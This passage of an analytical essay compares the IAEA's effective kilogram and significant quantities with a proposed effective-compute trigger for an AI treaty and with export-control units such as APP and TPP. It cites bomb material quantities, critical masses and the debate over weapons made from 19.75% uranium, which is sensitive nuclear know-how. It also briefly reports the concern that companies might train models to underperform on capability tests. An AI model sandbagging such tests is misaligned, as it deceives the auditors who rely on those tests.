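| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 |
| Uranium-233, pure | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 |
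| Uranium at 93% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 27 kg | about 23 |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 125 kg | 5 |
| Uranium just under 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 375 kg | about 15 |
| Uranium at 5% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,500 kg | 3.75 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium, 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |

Part of the spread comes from the 1961 decision to count fully enriched uranium the same as plutonium. The significant quantities imply that a bomb-maker needs about three times as much uranium-235 as plutonium, which is probably closer to the truth. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, of the material needed for a 20-kiloton weapon. A designer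 with little technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, while a very skilled one would need 3 kg of the plutonium or 5 kg of the uranium.

The rest comes from how each measure handles uranium. A significant quantity is defined by weight of uranium-235, so each kilogram of uranium counts in proportion to its enrichment, with a threefold jump at 20%. The number of effective kilograms rises with the square of enrichment and has no jump there. At 19.75% enrichment, 300 kg of uranium is 0.8 of a significant quantity and 11.7 effective kilograms. At 20%, it would be 2.4 significant quantities but only 12 effective kilograms.

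As far as one can tell, no one tried to match the effective kilogram's weights to the significant quantities, and the dates would have made it difficult. The IAEA's Board approved the effective kilogram for INFCIRC/153 in 1971. The agency's safeguards advisory group proposed the significant quantities in 1977, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

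They also do different jobs. A significant quantity is the size of diversion that inspectors must be able to detect. It allows for material lost during conversion and machining, so it is neither a critical mass nor the least that a bomb could contain. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that even specialists tend to treat it as the amount needed to make one bomb. He adds that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg.

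The effective kilogram only sets a state's duties and its inspection ceilings. If a significant quantity is too high, a state might divert enough nuclear material for a weapon without inspectors noticing. If an effective-kilogram weight is wrong, some plants face a higher or lower inspection ceiling than they should. The IAEA can correct for part of that when it plans inspections.

The difference can be large for an individual site. Fifty tonnes of natural uranium at a location with no reactor or processing plant are five significant quantities and five effective kilograms, so the IAEA may make one routine inspection a year. Eight kilograms of plutonium in a laboratory are only one significant quantity, but the ceiling is 450 person-days of routine inspection a year. This seems sensible, since the plutonium is much closer to being a weapon.

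### Radiation, chemical form and uranium-233

A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram whether it is metal in a vault or spread through several dozen irradiated fuel assemblies, although the metal could be made into a bomb much sooner. The IAEA glossary estimates that pure plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks to turn into finished weapon components, a little longer than metal. It estimates one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, because the fuel is intensely radioactive and someone has to dissolve it and separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding.

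The IAEA deals with this through timing instead of weight. Under the traditional criteria that DFAT describes, inspectors aim to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in irradiated fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. An inspection plan therefore has separate numbers for amount and urgency, so the effective kilogram does not have to represent both.

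The unit also does not distinguish between grades of plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% plutonium-240, an isotope that emits stray neutrons and can set off the chain reaction too early. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors contains 19% or more. DFAT raised the possibility of separate categories for low-, normal- and high-burn-up plutonium, and a new category for uranium enriched to near 20%. But it cautioned that a longer list of categories might leave inspectors less room to use their judgement.

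The treatment of uranium-233 is a clearer mistake. Paragraph 104 adds it to uranium-235 when calculating enrichment, as if the two were interchangeable, but uranium-233 has a bare critical mass of about 16 kg, a third of uranium-235's. Forsberg and colleagues, who worked at Oak Ridge and two US weapons laboratories, studied how much uranium-233 must be diluted to be as hard to use in a weapon as uranium-235 at 20%.

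They compared the materials in two ways. First they found the mixtures with equal critical masses, and uranium with 12% uranium-233 matched uranium with 20% uranium-235 at about 750 kg. Then they held the mass fixed, at roughly the size of an early bomb core, and calculated how strongly each mixture would multiply neutrons. That put the match at about 11.5%. They proposed treating a mixture as effectively unusable in weapons if

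(weight of uranium-233 + 0.6 × weight of uranium-235) ÷ total weight of uranium < 0.12

By this rule, uranium with 12% uranium-233 is as usable in a weapon as uranium with 20% uranium-235. But a kilogram of the first counts as 0.0144 effective kilograms and a kilogram of the second as 0.04, nearly three times as much. A simple fix would be to divide the uranium-233 content by 0.6 before squaring it, which turns 12% into 20% and makes the two weights equal. Pure uranium-233 would then count as about 2.8 effective kilograms per kilogram, close to the ratio of uranium-235's critical mass to uranium-233's.

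The error has mattered little so far because uranium-233 is scarce and rarely diluted. The United States had only about two tonnes of it in 1998, and producers make it nearly pure by irradiating thorium. The error would matter much more if a large thorium fuel industry developed.

Charles Bathke and colleagues at Los Alamos went further and devised a score for "material attractiveness" that includes heat and radiation:

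score = 1 − log₁₀[ M/800 + (M × h)/4,500 + (M/50) × (D/500)^3.32 ]

M is the bare critical mass in kilograms, and h is the heat the material gives off in watts per kilogram. D is the dose rate, in rads per hour, one metre from a piece weighing a fifth of the critical mass. Bathke's group regards material that scores above 1 as attractive for a weapon and material below 1 as unattractive.

For uranium-235 and uranium-238, heat and radiation are negligible and only the first term matters. With the Oak Ridge critical masses, pure uranium-235 scores about 2.2 and uranium at 20% scores just over 1. Pure uranium-233 scores about 2.7, if it is free of the strongly radioactive impurities that often come with it. Because of the exponent, doubling the dose rate multiplies the radiation term by ten, so freshly discharged reactor fuel scores low and becomes more attractive as its radioactivity decays.

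This score describes a material much better than the square of its enrichment does, but it would make a poor accounting unit. It doesn't depend on how much of the material there is, so adding up the scores of everything on a site would produce a meaningless number. It would also change as the material decayed. An accountant can calculate effective kilograms from entries already in the ledger, and the drafters apparently thought that was worth some loss of accuracy.

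### The dispute over uranium just under 20%

The IAEA classes uranium below 20% as "indirect-use" material, meaning a state would have to enrich or irradiate it before using it in a weapon. Hafstad had been less confident of this. He thought a weapon made from 20% uranium "would require the utmost ingenuity", but did not rule it out, and wanted to limit each country to the 31 kg given by his formula.

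The limit on quantity did not last. According to Brown and Glaser, a single research reactor of a popular type held 20 to 30 kg of such fuel in its core, so any country with two of them would have exceeded the limit. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20% ceiling as well and began exporting weapons-grade uranium. In 1978 it started to develop low-enriched replacements and returned to the 20% figure, but did not restore the limit on quantity.

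This mattered little while only research reactors used the material. Now developers of small and advanced reactors want fuel enriched to 10% to 20%, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). A single core may need from a few hundred kilograms to many tonnes.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that a bomb made with between several hundred and about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% could match or exceed the 15-kiloton yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They used a Manhattan Project formula that estimates yield from the size of the core and the growth rate of the chain reaction. A thousand kilograms would form a ball 46 cm across, and the complete device would fit in a delivery van. They put the practical lower limit for weapons at about 12% enrichment and recommended keeping power-reactor fuel below 10% to 12%.

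Cosgrove and Read (2024) objected in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the formula does not apply to such weak material. Releasing a kiloton requires the neutron population to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) some 53 times. In ordinary weapons material, it grows by that factor at least 100 times per microsecond, so the explosion is over in about half a microsecond, while the core is still fully compressed.

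Cosgrove and Read simulated uranium at 19.75% and never got above 25 per microsecond, or about 5 with what they considered more realistic compression. At the lower rate, reaching a kiloton would take more than ten microseconds, and the core may have sprung apart by then. They also noted that the same formula predicts a yield of about 50 kilotons from ten tonnes of uranium at 6%, which few people would find credible.

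This is a strong objection to the yield estimate, but it does not show that the weapon is impossible. Cosgrove and Read concede that a designer could in principle introduce the neutrons early, so that the reaction peaks at the right moment, though this would take precise control. No one can settle the matter from open sources. Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, who led the Los Alamos division that designed nuclear weapons. Kemp and colleagues point to his 1984 testimony to Congress that uranium is usable down to 10%. Cosgrove and Read reply that he also called the design penalties "quite tremendous".

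Kemp and colleagues also expected a lower enrichment limit to have "only modest economic consequences" for many designs. Cosgrove and Read answered that fast reactors fuelled with uranium need it enriched to more than 12% to run at all. If the limit ruled that out, reactor builders might turn to plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, and this could undermine the limit's non-proliferation purpose.

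The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, was also unconvinced. It pointed to more than 60 years of research reactors running on such fuel with no evidence of attempted diversion, and insisted that any change should be made through the IAEA, not by the United States alone. The record is somewhat reassuring, but those reactors held far less material than the new ones would.

IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration said her agency was "finalizing plans" to commission the National Academies to study the risks. Lyman returned to the subject that November in an article about a newly declassified document from almost 50 years earlier, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards. In the article's opening,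 reposted in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, November 10, 2025* (2025), he concludes that reactors using this fuel urgently need an international review.

If Kemp and colleagues are right, another part of the system needs repair more than the effective kilogram does. The number of effective kilograms does not jump at 20% enrichment, and their 1,000 kg of uranium already comes to 39 effective kilograms. The significant quantity is not obviously wrong either. At 19.75% enrichment, its 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 380 kg of uranium, which is within the range they think could make a bomb.

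The bigger problem would be detection time. Fresh fuel at 19.75% is indirect-use material, so it falls under the one-year detection goal. If the IAEA reclassified it as direct-use material, the goal would drop to one month and, on the present values, a significant quantity would fall from 380 kg to 127 kg, but the fuel's weight in effective kilograms would stay the same.

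## The case for a treaty trigger in effective compute

A tonne of uranium at 5% enrichment counts as 2.5 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90% counts as 810, but a limit in plain kilograms would treat the two alike. A treaty limit in raw FLOP has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a run with an old training method from one with a much better method. This weakness grows with time, because 10²⁵ FLOP will almost certainly produce a more capable model in ten years than it does now, whereas uranium at 5% will be exactly as useful to a bomb-maker as it is today.

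### How a fixed limit loosens

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. The real rate is disputed, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary safety rules, uses threefold in a worked example. If a treaty requires a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, then a year later a developer can stay under that threshold and still train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties signed. After two years, that figure rises to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

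The treaty drafts by Miotti and by Aguirre set the compute threshold for an outright ban a hundred times higher than the one for licensing or monitoring. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take a little over four years for runs below the lower threshold to reach the capability that the ban originally covered. This could happen without anyone breaking the treaty or amending its text.

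*Beyond the threshold*, a forum post about compute rules, argues that a fixed threshold will always go out of date. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched existing systems at a fraction of their cost, and it describes such gains as normal in the history of computing.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, for instance by fine-tuning it on further examples. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually cost about 1% as much as the main run.

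Adding 1% to a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP brings it to 8.08 × 10²⁴, still well below a limit of 10²⁵. But if the extra work improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, the model performs as if it had taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though a raw count includes only the 1% increase.

### The calculation

Effective compute has the same form as the effective kilogram, an amount multiplied by a factor:

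effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor compares the developer's method with an older reference method at the same level of performance:

efficiency factor = FLOP the reference method needs ÷ FLOP the new method needs

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In small trial runs, the reference method needs 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the developer's method needs only 10²¹, so the factor is 9. The planned run then comes to

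(3 × 10²⁴) × 9 = 2.7 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP

With a limit of 10²⁵, the raw count is less than a third of the limit and the effective count is nearly three times the limit. This ninefold difference is plausible, since two years of threefold annual improvement would produce it.

An efficiency factor is meaningless without a specified reference method, its date and a measure of performance. The date must stay fixed, because if the parties compared each run with the previous year's best method, the factor would stay at about three however much the technology had improved.

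Language-model researchers often measure performance by cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A different test could give the same run a different effective compute. If the developer's method needed a ninth of the reference compute to match the reference loss, but a third to match the reference score on a coding exam, the run would count as 9 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP by the exam score and would not need a licence.

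The calculation also assumes that a factor measured in a small trial still holds in a run 3,000 times larger. A developer can avoid that assumption by measuring the finished model instead. It trains a series of increasingly large models with the reference method, plots their loss against their compute, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's loss. This estimate is more reliable, but it is available only after the run that the licence was supposed to control.

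### What a weighted limit would do to incentives

Under a limit on raw FLOP, better training methods are the main legal way to build a stronger model without a licence. The treaty would therefore push money and researchers towards algorithmic efficiency, and the models allowed without a licence would probably improve faster than they would have without the treaty. Under a limit weighted by efficiency, a developer whose method is nine times as efficient is allowed a ninth as many FLOP. Developers would still want better methods, since they save chips and electricity, but could no longer use them to get round the treaty.

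A weighted limit would also put safe but inefficient methods at less of a disadvantage. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation should give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. A raw limit of 10²⁵ FLOP discourages this, because a company that used such an algorithm could build only what its competitors could build with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the safer algorithm had a weight of 0.1, the company could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP before it needed a licence, so choosing it would no longer mean building a less capable model.

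Governments might care more about parity. If two rivals accept the same limit on raw compute, the one with much better methods can train a much stronger model. A government that suspected it was behind on methods would have good reason to refuse those terms. A limit weighted by methods would offer it roughly equal capability, but it would have to believe the weighting factor its rival declared.

### An illustrative treaty definition

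A treaty could give each class of training method a weight, as paragraph 104 of INFCIRC/153 does for nuclear materials. The definition below is an invented example, and its classes and weights are not based on any existing proposal or measurements.

> This treaty measures training runs in effective FLOP. The developer calculates a run's effective FLOP by multiplying its training compute, in FLOP, by the weight of its training method in the table. The reference method is the one described in Annex 1, as it stood on 1 January 2027. The reference score is the loss stated in Annex 2, on the sealed test set kept under that annex. If a developer trains an existing model further, the developer treats all the model's training as a single run with a single method.

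| Class of method | Compute needed to reach the reference score, as a share of what the reference method needs | Weight | Largest run within 10²⁵ effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than a half | 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B | From a fifth to a half | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| C | From a fifteenth to just under a fifth | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| D | Less than a fifteenth, or not yet tested | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

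The run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls in class C and needs a licence. The model that gained fivefold from fine-tuning also needs one. Its combined method needs a fifth of the reference compute, which puts it in class B, so its 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP is multiplied by three, giving about 2.4 × 10²⁵.

These coarse weights may be good enough. For any method between one and fifteen times as efficient as the reference, the weight is within a factor of two of the measured figure, while a raw count could be wrong by a factor of fifteen. The weights would jump awkwardly at class boundaries, so a method measured at 5.1 would have three times the weight of one measured at 4.9. Paragraph 104 has a smaller jump of the same kind at 0.5% enrichment, and nuclear inspectors have worked with it since the 1970s.

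Class D puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that kept its method secret would have its compute weighted by 27. If the method belonged in class B, the company could run nine times as much compute by submitting it for testing. Class D would not stop a developer from declaring an old method and using a new one.

Someone would have to settle a good deal before this definition could work:

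| Part of the definition | What someone would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Reference method | Which training recipe to use, and whether image, video or robotics models need their own |
| Reference date | Whether it stays fixed for the life of the treaty |
| Reference score | Which test and which score to use, and who keeps the test secret |
| Classes | Who runs the comparison, how large the trial runs must be, and when two recipes count as the same method |
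| Weights | Whether to take the middle of each range or the cautious end |
| Untested methods | How severe the default weight should be, and how long a developer may have to wait for a test |
| Further training | Who does the counting when another company refines the model, and whether to include the compute behind any AI-generated training data |

Drafting paragraph 104 also required judgements, but it was easier in one respect because enrichment is a property of the uranium, and two laboratories that measure the same sample should get the same answer. The efficiency of a training method depends on the reference and the test that the parties choose, so they can always turn a dispute about the weight into a dispute about the test.

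### Where AI companies have used the unit

Some AI companies have used effective compute as a trigger in rules they wrote for themselves. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced those documents.

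The companies' frameworks addressed similar risks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that all three covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously.

Anthropic's policy shows why a company would want to measure training in effective compute. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability level, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous level is at 6 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP and the warning level is at 10²⁶. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just short of the warning level without triggering the warning, then trains it for another factor of four before testing it again. The model is then at almost 4 × 10²⁶, past the warning level but still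 a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, and Anthropic would pause training unless the stronger safeguards were ready.

This arithmetic does not work for raw FLOP. If the company switched to a method twice as efficient between tests, a fourfold increase in raw compute would be an eightfold increase in effective compute, and the model could pass both the warning level and the dangerous level before the next test.

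Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the amount of compute a model's training would have required without any improvements in technique. To measure it, the company tracked how capabilities grew with scale, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example measure. This method works backwards from a model's performance, and it suited Anthropic's purpose because the company could measure a model partway through training and stop training it.

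To check for a fourfold increase, the company also needed only the ratio of a new model's effective compute to that of its last tested model, which it could calculate from data it already held. It did not need a reference method that competitors accepted, and they had no reason to dispute the result. A treaty would need one scale for every developer, which is much harder. The company policies are therefore evidence that engineers can work with the unit, but fairly weak evidence that governments could.

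Anthropic then gave up these rules in stages. After a year, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold gap, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. It explains in the current policy's change log that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

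In that revision, the company kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It said that testing every three months had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has no testing interval in effective compute. Anthropic probably removed the interval in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It gives no specific reason in the change log, and the closest it comes is a general remark in the policy that AI is developing too rapidly for the company to say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

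Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed for the main risks. The trigger for this separate analysis is now the company's own judgement about capability.

Anthropic's policy has also cut back a second use of effective compute. In 2025 it had a threshold for AI systems that could dramatically speed up "the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute. The current version refers instead to the rate of progress in overall capabilities and mentions effective compute only in a footnote explaining what doubling that rate would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an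 81-fold scaleup. Anthropic says that even in this form the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This history is limited evidence against a treaty trigger in effective compute. Anthropic abandoned the sixfold gap because it could not predict how much more scaling would make a model dangerous, which is a different problem from comparing two training methods. A treaty trigger would not require that prediction, because it would only select training runs for a closer look. Still, Anthropic explained its use of effective compute more fully than any other company and was well placed to measure it, but no longer uses the unit.

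### Use in forecasting

Forecasters use effective compute because it puts spending, chips and research on one scale. It is the central quantity in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. A user chooses assumptions about investment and technology, and the model calculates the consequences.

Investment buys chips, and hardware research increases the computation each dollar buys. Software research raises the efficiency factor, which is the number of effective FLOP (eFLOP) that developers get from each physical FLOP. Developers divide the resulting stock of effective compute between training new models and running existing ones. Using more for training increases the share of human work that AI can do, and using more to run models increases the number of "digital workers" available to do that work. The extra output pays for more investment, and the cycle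 repeats.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the framework "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension" and does not capture how an improvement may be worth more at one scale of computing than at another. The framework also leaves out the availability and quality of data.

This is workable for a forecaster, because anyone who doubts Epoch's assumption about software progress can enter a different one and see how much the forecast changes. But a licensing authority has to choose one rate of software progress, and a developer whose effective compute is just over the threshold will want to know why the authority didn't choose a slightly lower rate.

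### Who has proposed it for a treaty

Hardly anyone has made the case for a treaty trigger in effective compute. The four treaty drafts that name training limits all state them in plain FLOP, as does the EU's AI Act. The US executive order of October 2023 also used plain FLOP, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and they advise regulators against relying on it.

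Many people who write about compute limits nonetheless worry about the problem that effective compute is meant to solve. The draft text *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover advances in methods that reduce the computing resources, data or time a developer needs. To turn this definition into an efficiency factor, a drafter would only have to measure the reduction and multiply by it.

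Scher's draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the more drastic approach of keeping the limit in raw FLOP and restricting research into better algorithms. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, training compute tracks capabilities reasonably well, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". Here MIRI comes close to conceding the case for effective compute. If a raw limit works well only while algorithms stay the same, the parties must either stop algorithms from improving or adjust for the improvement.

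Preventing algorithmic progress may be harder than adjusting the limit for it. Prevention means policing what researchers work on, and a new algorithm can spread in a short document or a conversation. If one got past the controls, developers could immediately train more capable models under the same raw compute limit. A limit on effective compute would let research continue but allow fewer FLOP to anyone who used the results. That would be less intrusive, although it would not stop someone outside the treaty from using the same results without a limit.

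Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoid the problem differently. They wrote mainly about US law, but think their proposals are also promising for an international agreement. Under one proposal, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would measure the capabilities of the best models, perhaps with an index that combines many tests, and the government would adjust the shares if progress were too fast. Another proposal would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

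An effective-compute trigger would apply before a training run starts, when the developer has a plan, a method and a number of FLOP, and when refusing a licence can still prevent the run. Capability tests would measure directly what effective compute only estimates, but auditors cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Lifland and colleagues also expect that companies might train their models to underperform on the tests, though they think auditors could probably detect this.

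## The case for weighting only the hardware

A treaty could adjust for differences between machines and leave algorithms out. Rival governments would then have little to dispute in the calculation, because a chip's speed is on its data sheet, whereas finding a run's effective compute requires testing its training method against an older one. This approach is less ambitious than effective compute but has a much longer record. Export controls have rated computers in weighted units since the early 1990s.

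*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the requirements for a computer performance rating. The rating must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must produce a single number for a given computer. Effective compute fails the second requirement because it adjusts for software.

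The committee of officials and industry engineers behind the guide noted that tuning and a better compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, could double a computer's speed on some applications. They left this out because no simple formula could capture it without test runs. An error of a factor of two is probably acceptable in an export rule. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a unit that leaves out those gains will be off by more than a factor of two within eight months.

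### Composite Theoretical Performance

The United States rated computers for export by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) from August 1991 to April 2006. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Computers store each number as a string of bits, and a longer string allows more precision. CTP counted operations on numbers of any length but gave the short ones less weight:

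weight of an operation = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted as 1, and one on 8-bit numbers as about 0.42.

Short operations caused much of the trouble. By the 2000s, cheap processors had multimedia instructions that performed many of them at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), counting these operations overstated a machine's capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the capacity of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Officials considered these machines much more important to national security than clusters of ordinary processors, but the formula didn't distinguish between them.

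CTP had also become hard to calculate. Some ratings required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed about the result. Starting in 1999, people suggested alternatives, which ranged from counting processors to using a formula that included the speed of the memory and of the links between processors. The bureau found that all of them either raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data than CTP.

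### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new unit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members accepted it unanimously. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each processor contributes

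64-bit operations per cycle × cycles per second × W

where W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The total is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

Suppose a computer has 1,000 processors, each performing four operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second. Each processor performs 10 billion operations a second, so the computer performs 10 trillion. Its rating is 3 WT if the processors are non-vector and 9 WT if they are vector.

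The two values of W came from tests of what fraction of their theoretical speed the machines reached on real applications. The bureau called the 0.3 "a rough approximation". The line between the two classes is sharp. A processor with fewer than eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers), or with room for fewer than 64 elements in each, gets a third of the weight of a vector processor.

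A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. This was sensible for rating machines that run scientific simulations, but it makes the unit useless for AI, because most training uses shorter numbers and any number of chips designed only for 16-bit arithmetic would rate zero.

The rule on networks would be just as unsuitable. A server with four of AMD's 2.6 GHz Opteron processors rates 0.00624 WT. A thousand of these servers linked by Ethernet also rate 0.00624 WT, because APP doesn't combine the ratings of machines connected by a standard network. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 comparable processors rates about 1.6 WT, because Cray linked them with a network of its own design. AI data centres commonly use Ethernet or InfiniBand, both of which the guide lists as standard networks. If a treaty copied this rule, a developer could assemble any number of chips this way without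 raising its rating.

### How the export limits moved

Until 1998, controls for national security reasons began at 260 MTOPS. The limit then rose to 2,000 and kept rising. But officials overlooked a provision on the timing of licence decisions in successive revisions, and in 2006 it still used a figure of 500 MTOPS.

When the bureau switched from MTOPS to WT, it had to convert several minor limits. For each one, officials found a chip whose CTP was at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. Treaty parties could convert their limits in a similar way if they wanted to replace a unit without renegotiating the whole treaty.

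The main APP limit for complete computers started at 0.75 WT, and the Wassenaar states have raised it at least four times. They raised it in December 2009, according to a US notice reposted by the trade-compliance service Visual Compliance; in December 2011, according to the Federal Register (2012); and in December 2015, according to another notice on Visual Compliance. In December 2021 they raised it from 29 WT to 70 WT, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The US limit therefore rose 93-fold between April 2006 and March 2023, doubling about every two and a half years.

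APP stayed in use for complete computers after the 2007 amendments added gigaFLOPS as a measure of processor performance. The claim in some reference works that gigaFLOPS replaced APP in November 2007 appears to be mistaken, since there was still an APP limit to raise in 2023. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department also publishes a control list with the 70 WT limit, and Intel was still publishing both APP and gigaFLOPS figures for its processors in April 2025.

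Officials mostly set the limit to keep pace with commercial computers. In 2005 they chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary machines already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. By 2022 commercial servers were approaching 29 WT, and banks and hospitals wanted them for their databases. The member states expected the new limit of 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth".

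A computer of 1 WT became too common to control, but that doesn't imply it became less useful for military work. An AI treaty meant to hold capability steady would have to lower its limit as algorithms improved, rather than raise it. The export record is good evidence that governments can share a hardware unit for decades, but weak evidence that they can use one to hold a hazard constant.

### Total Processing Performance

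The US controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised in October 2023 to restrict China's access further, use Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion, which gives 15,824.

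An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same in either format. This makes TPP a fair way to compare chips, and a manufacturer gains nothing by choosing which speed to advertise.

Export officials have now weighted short operations in three different ways. The table gives each operation's weight relative to a 64-bit operation, before any adjustment for vector processors.

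| Length of the numbers | CTP | APP | TPP | Plain count of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

The differences reflect the work that worried officials. Low-precision operations are of little use in the simulations that APP was meant for, but they make up most of an AI chip's work. So a hardware weight also reflects a judgement about use, even though every number in the formula comes from a data sheet, and it can go out of date when the use changes.

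Two rules from 2026 show how the United States applies TPP. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January. It covers exports to China and Macau of chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau used to presume it would refuse license applications for these exports. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including having an independent US laboratory test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications.

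The bandwidth limit exists because a fast processor sits idle if its memory can't supply data quickly enough. In 2006 the bureau rejected a formula that included memory bandwidth, and twenty years later it added bandwidth as a separate limit. Doing so avoids having to decide how many gigabytes per second equal one unit of TPP, but it gives up the 2006 guide's goal of a single number.

The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers remote access. A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms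 embargo.

That limit equals about 758 H100s. The rule adds up the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting chips between two linked buildings. This is a large change from APP, under which a thousand linked servers could count as a single server.

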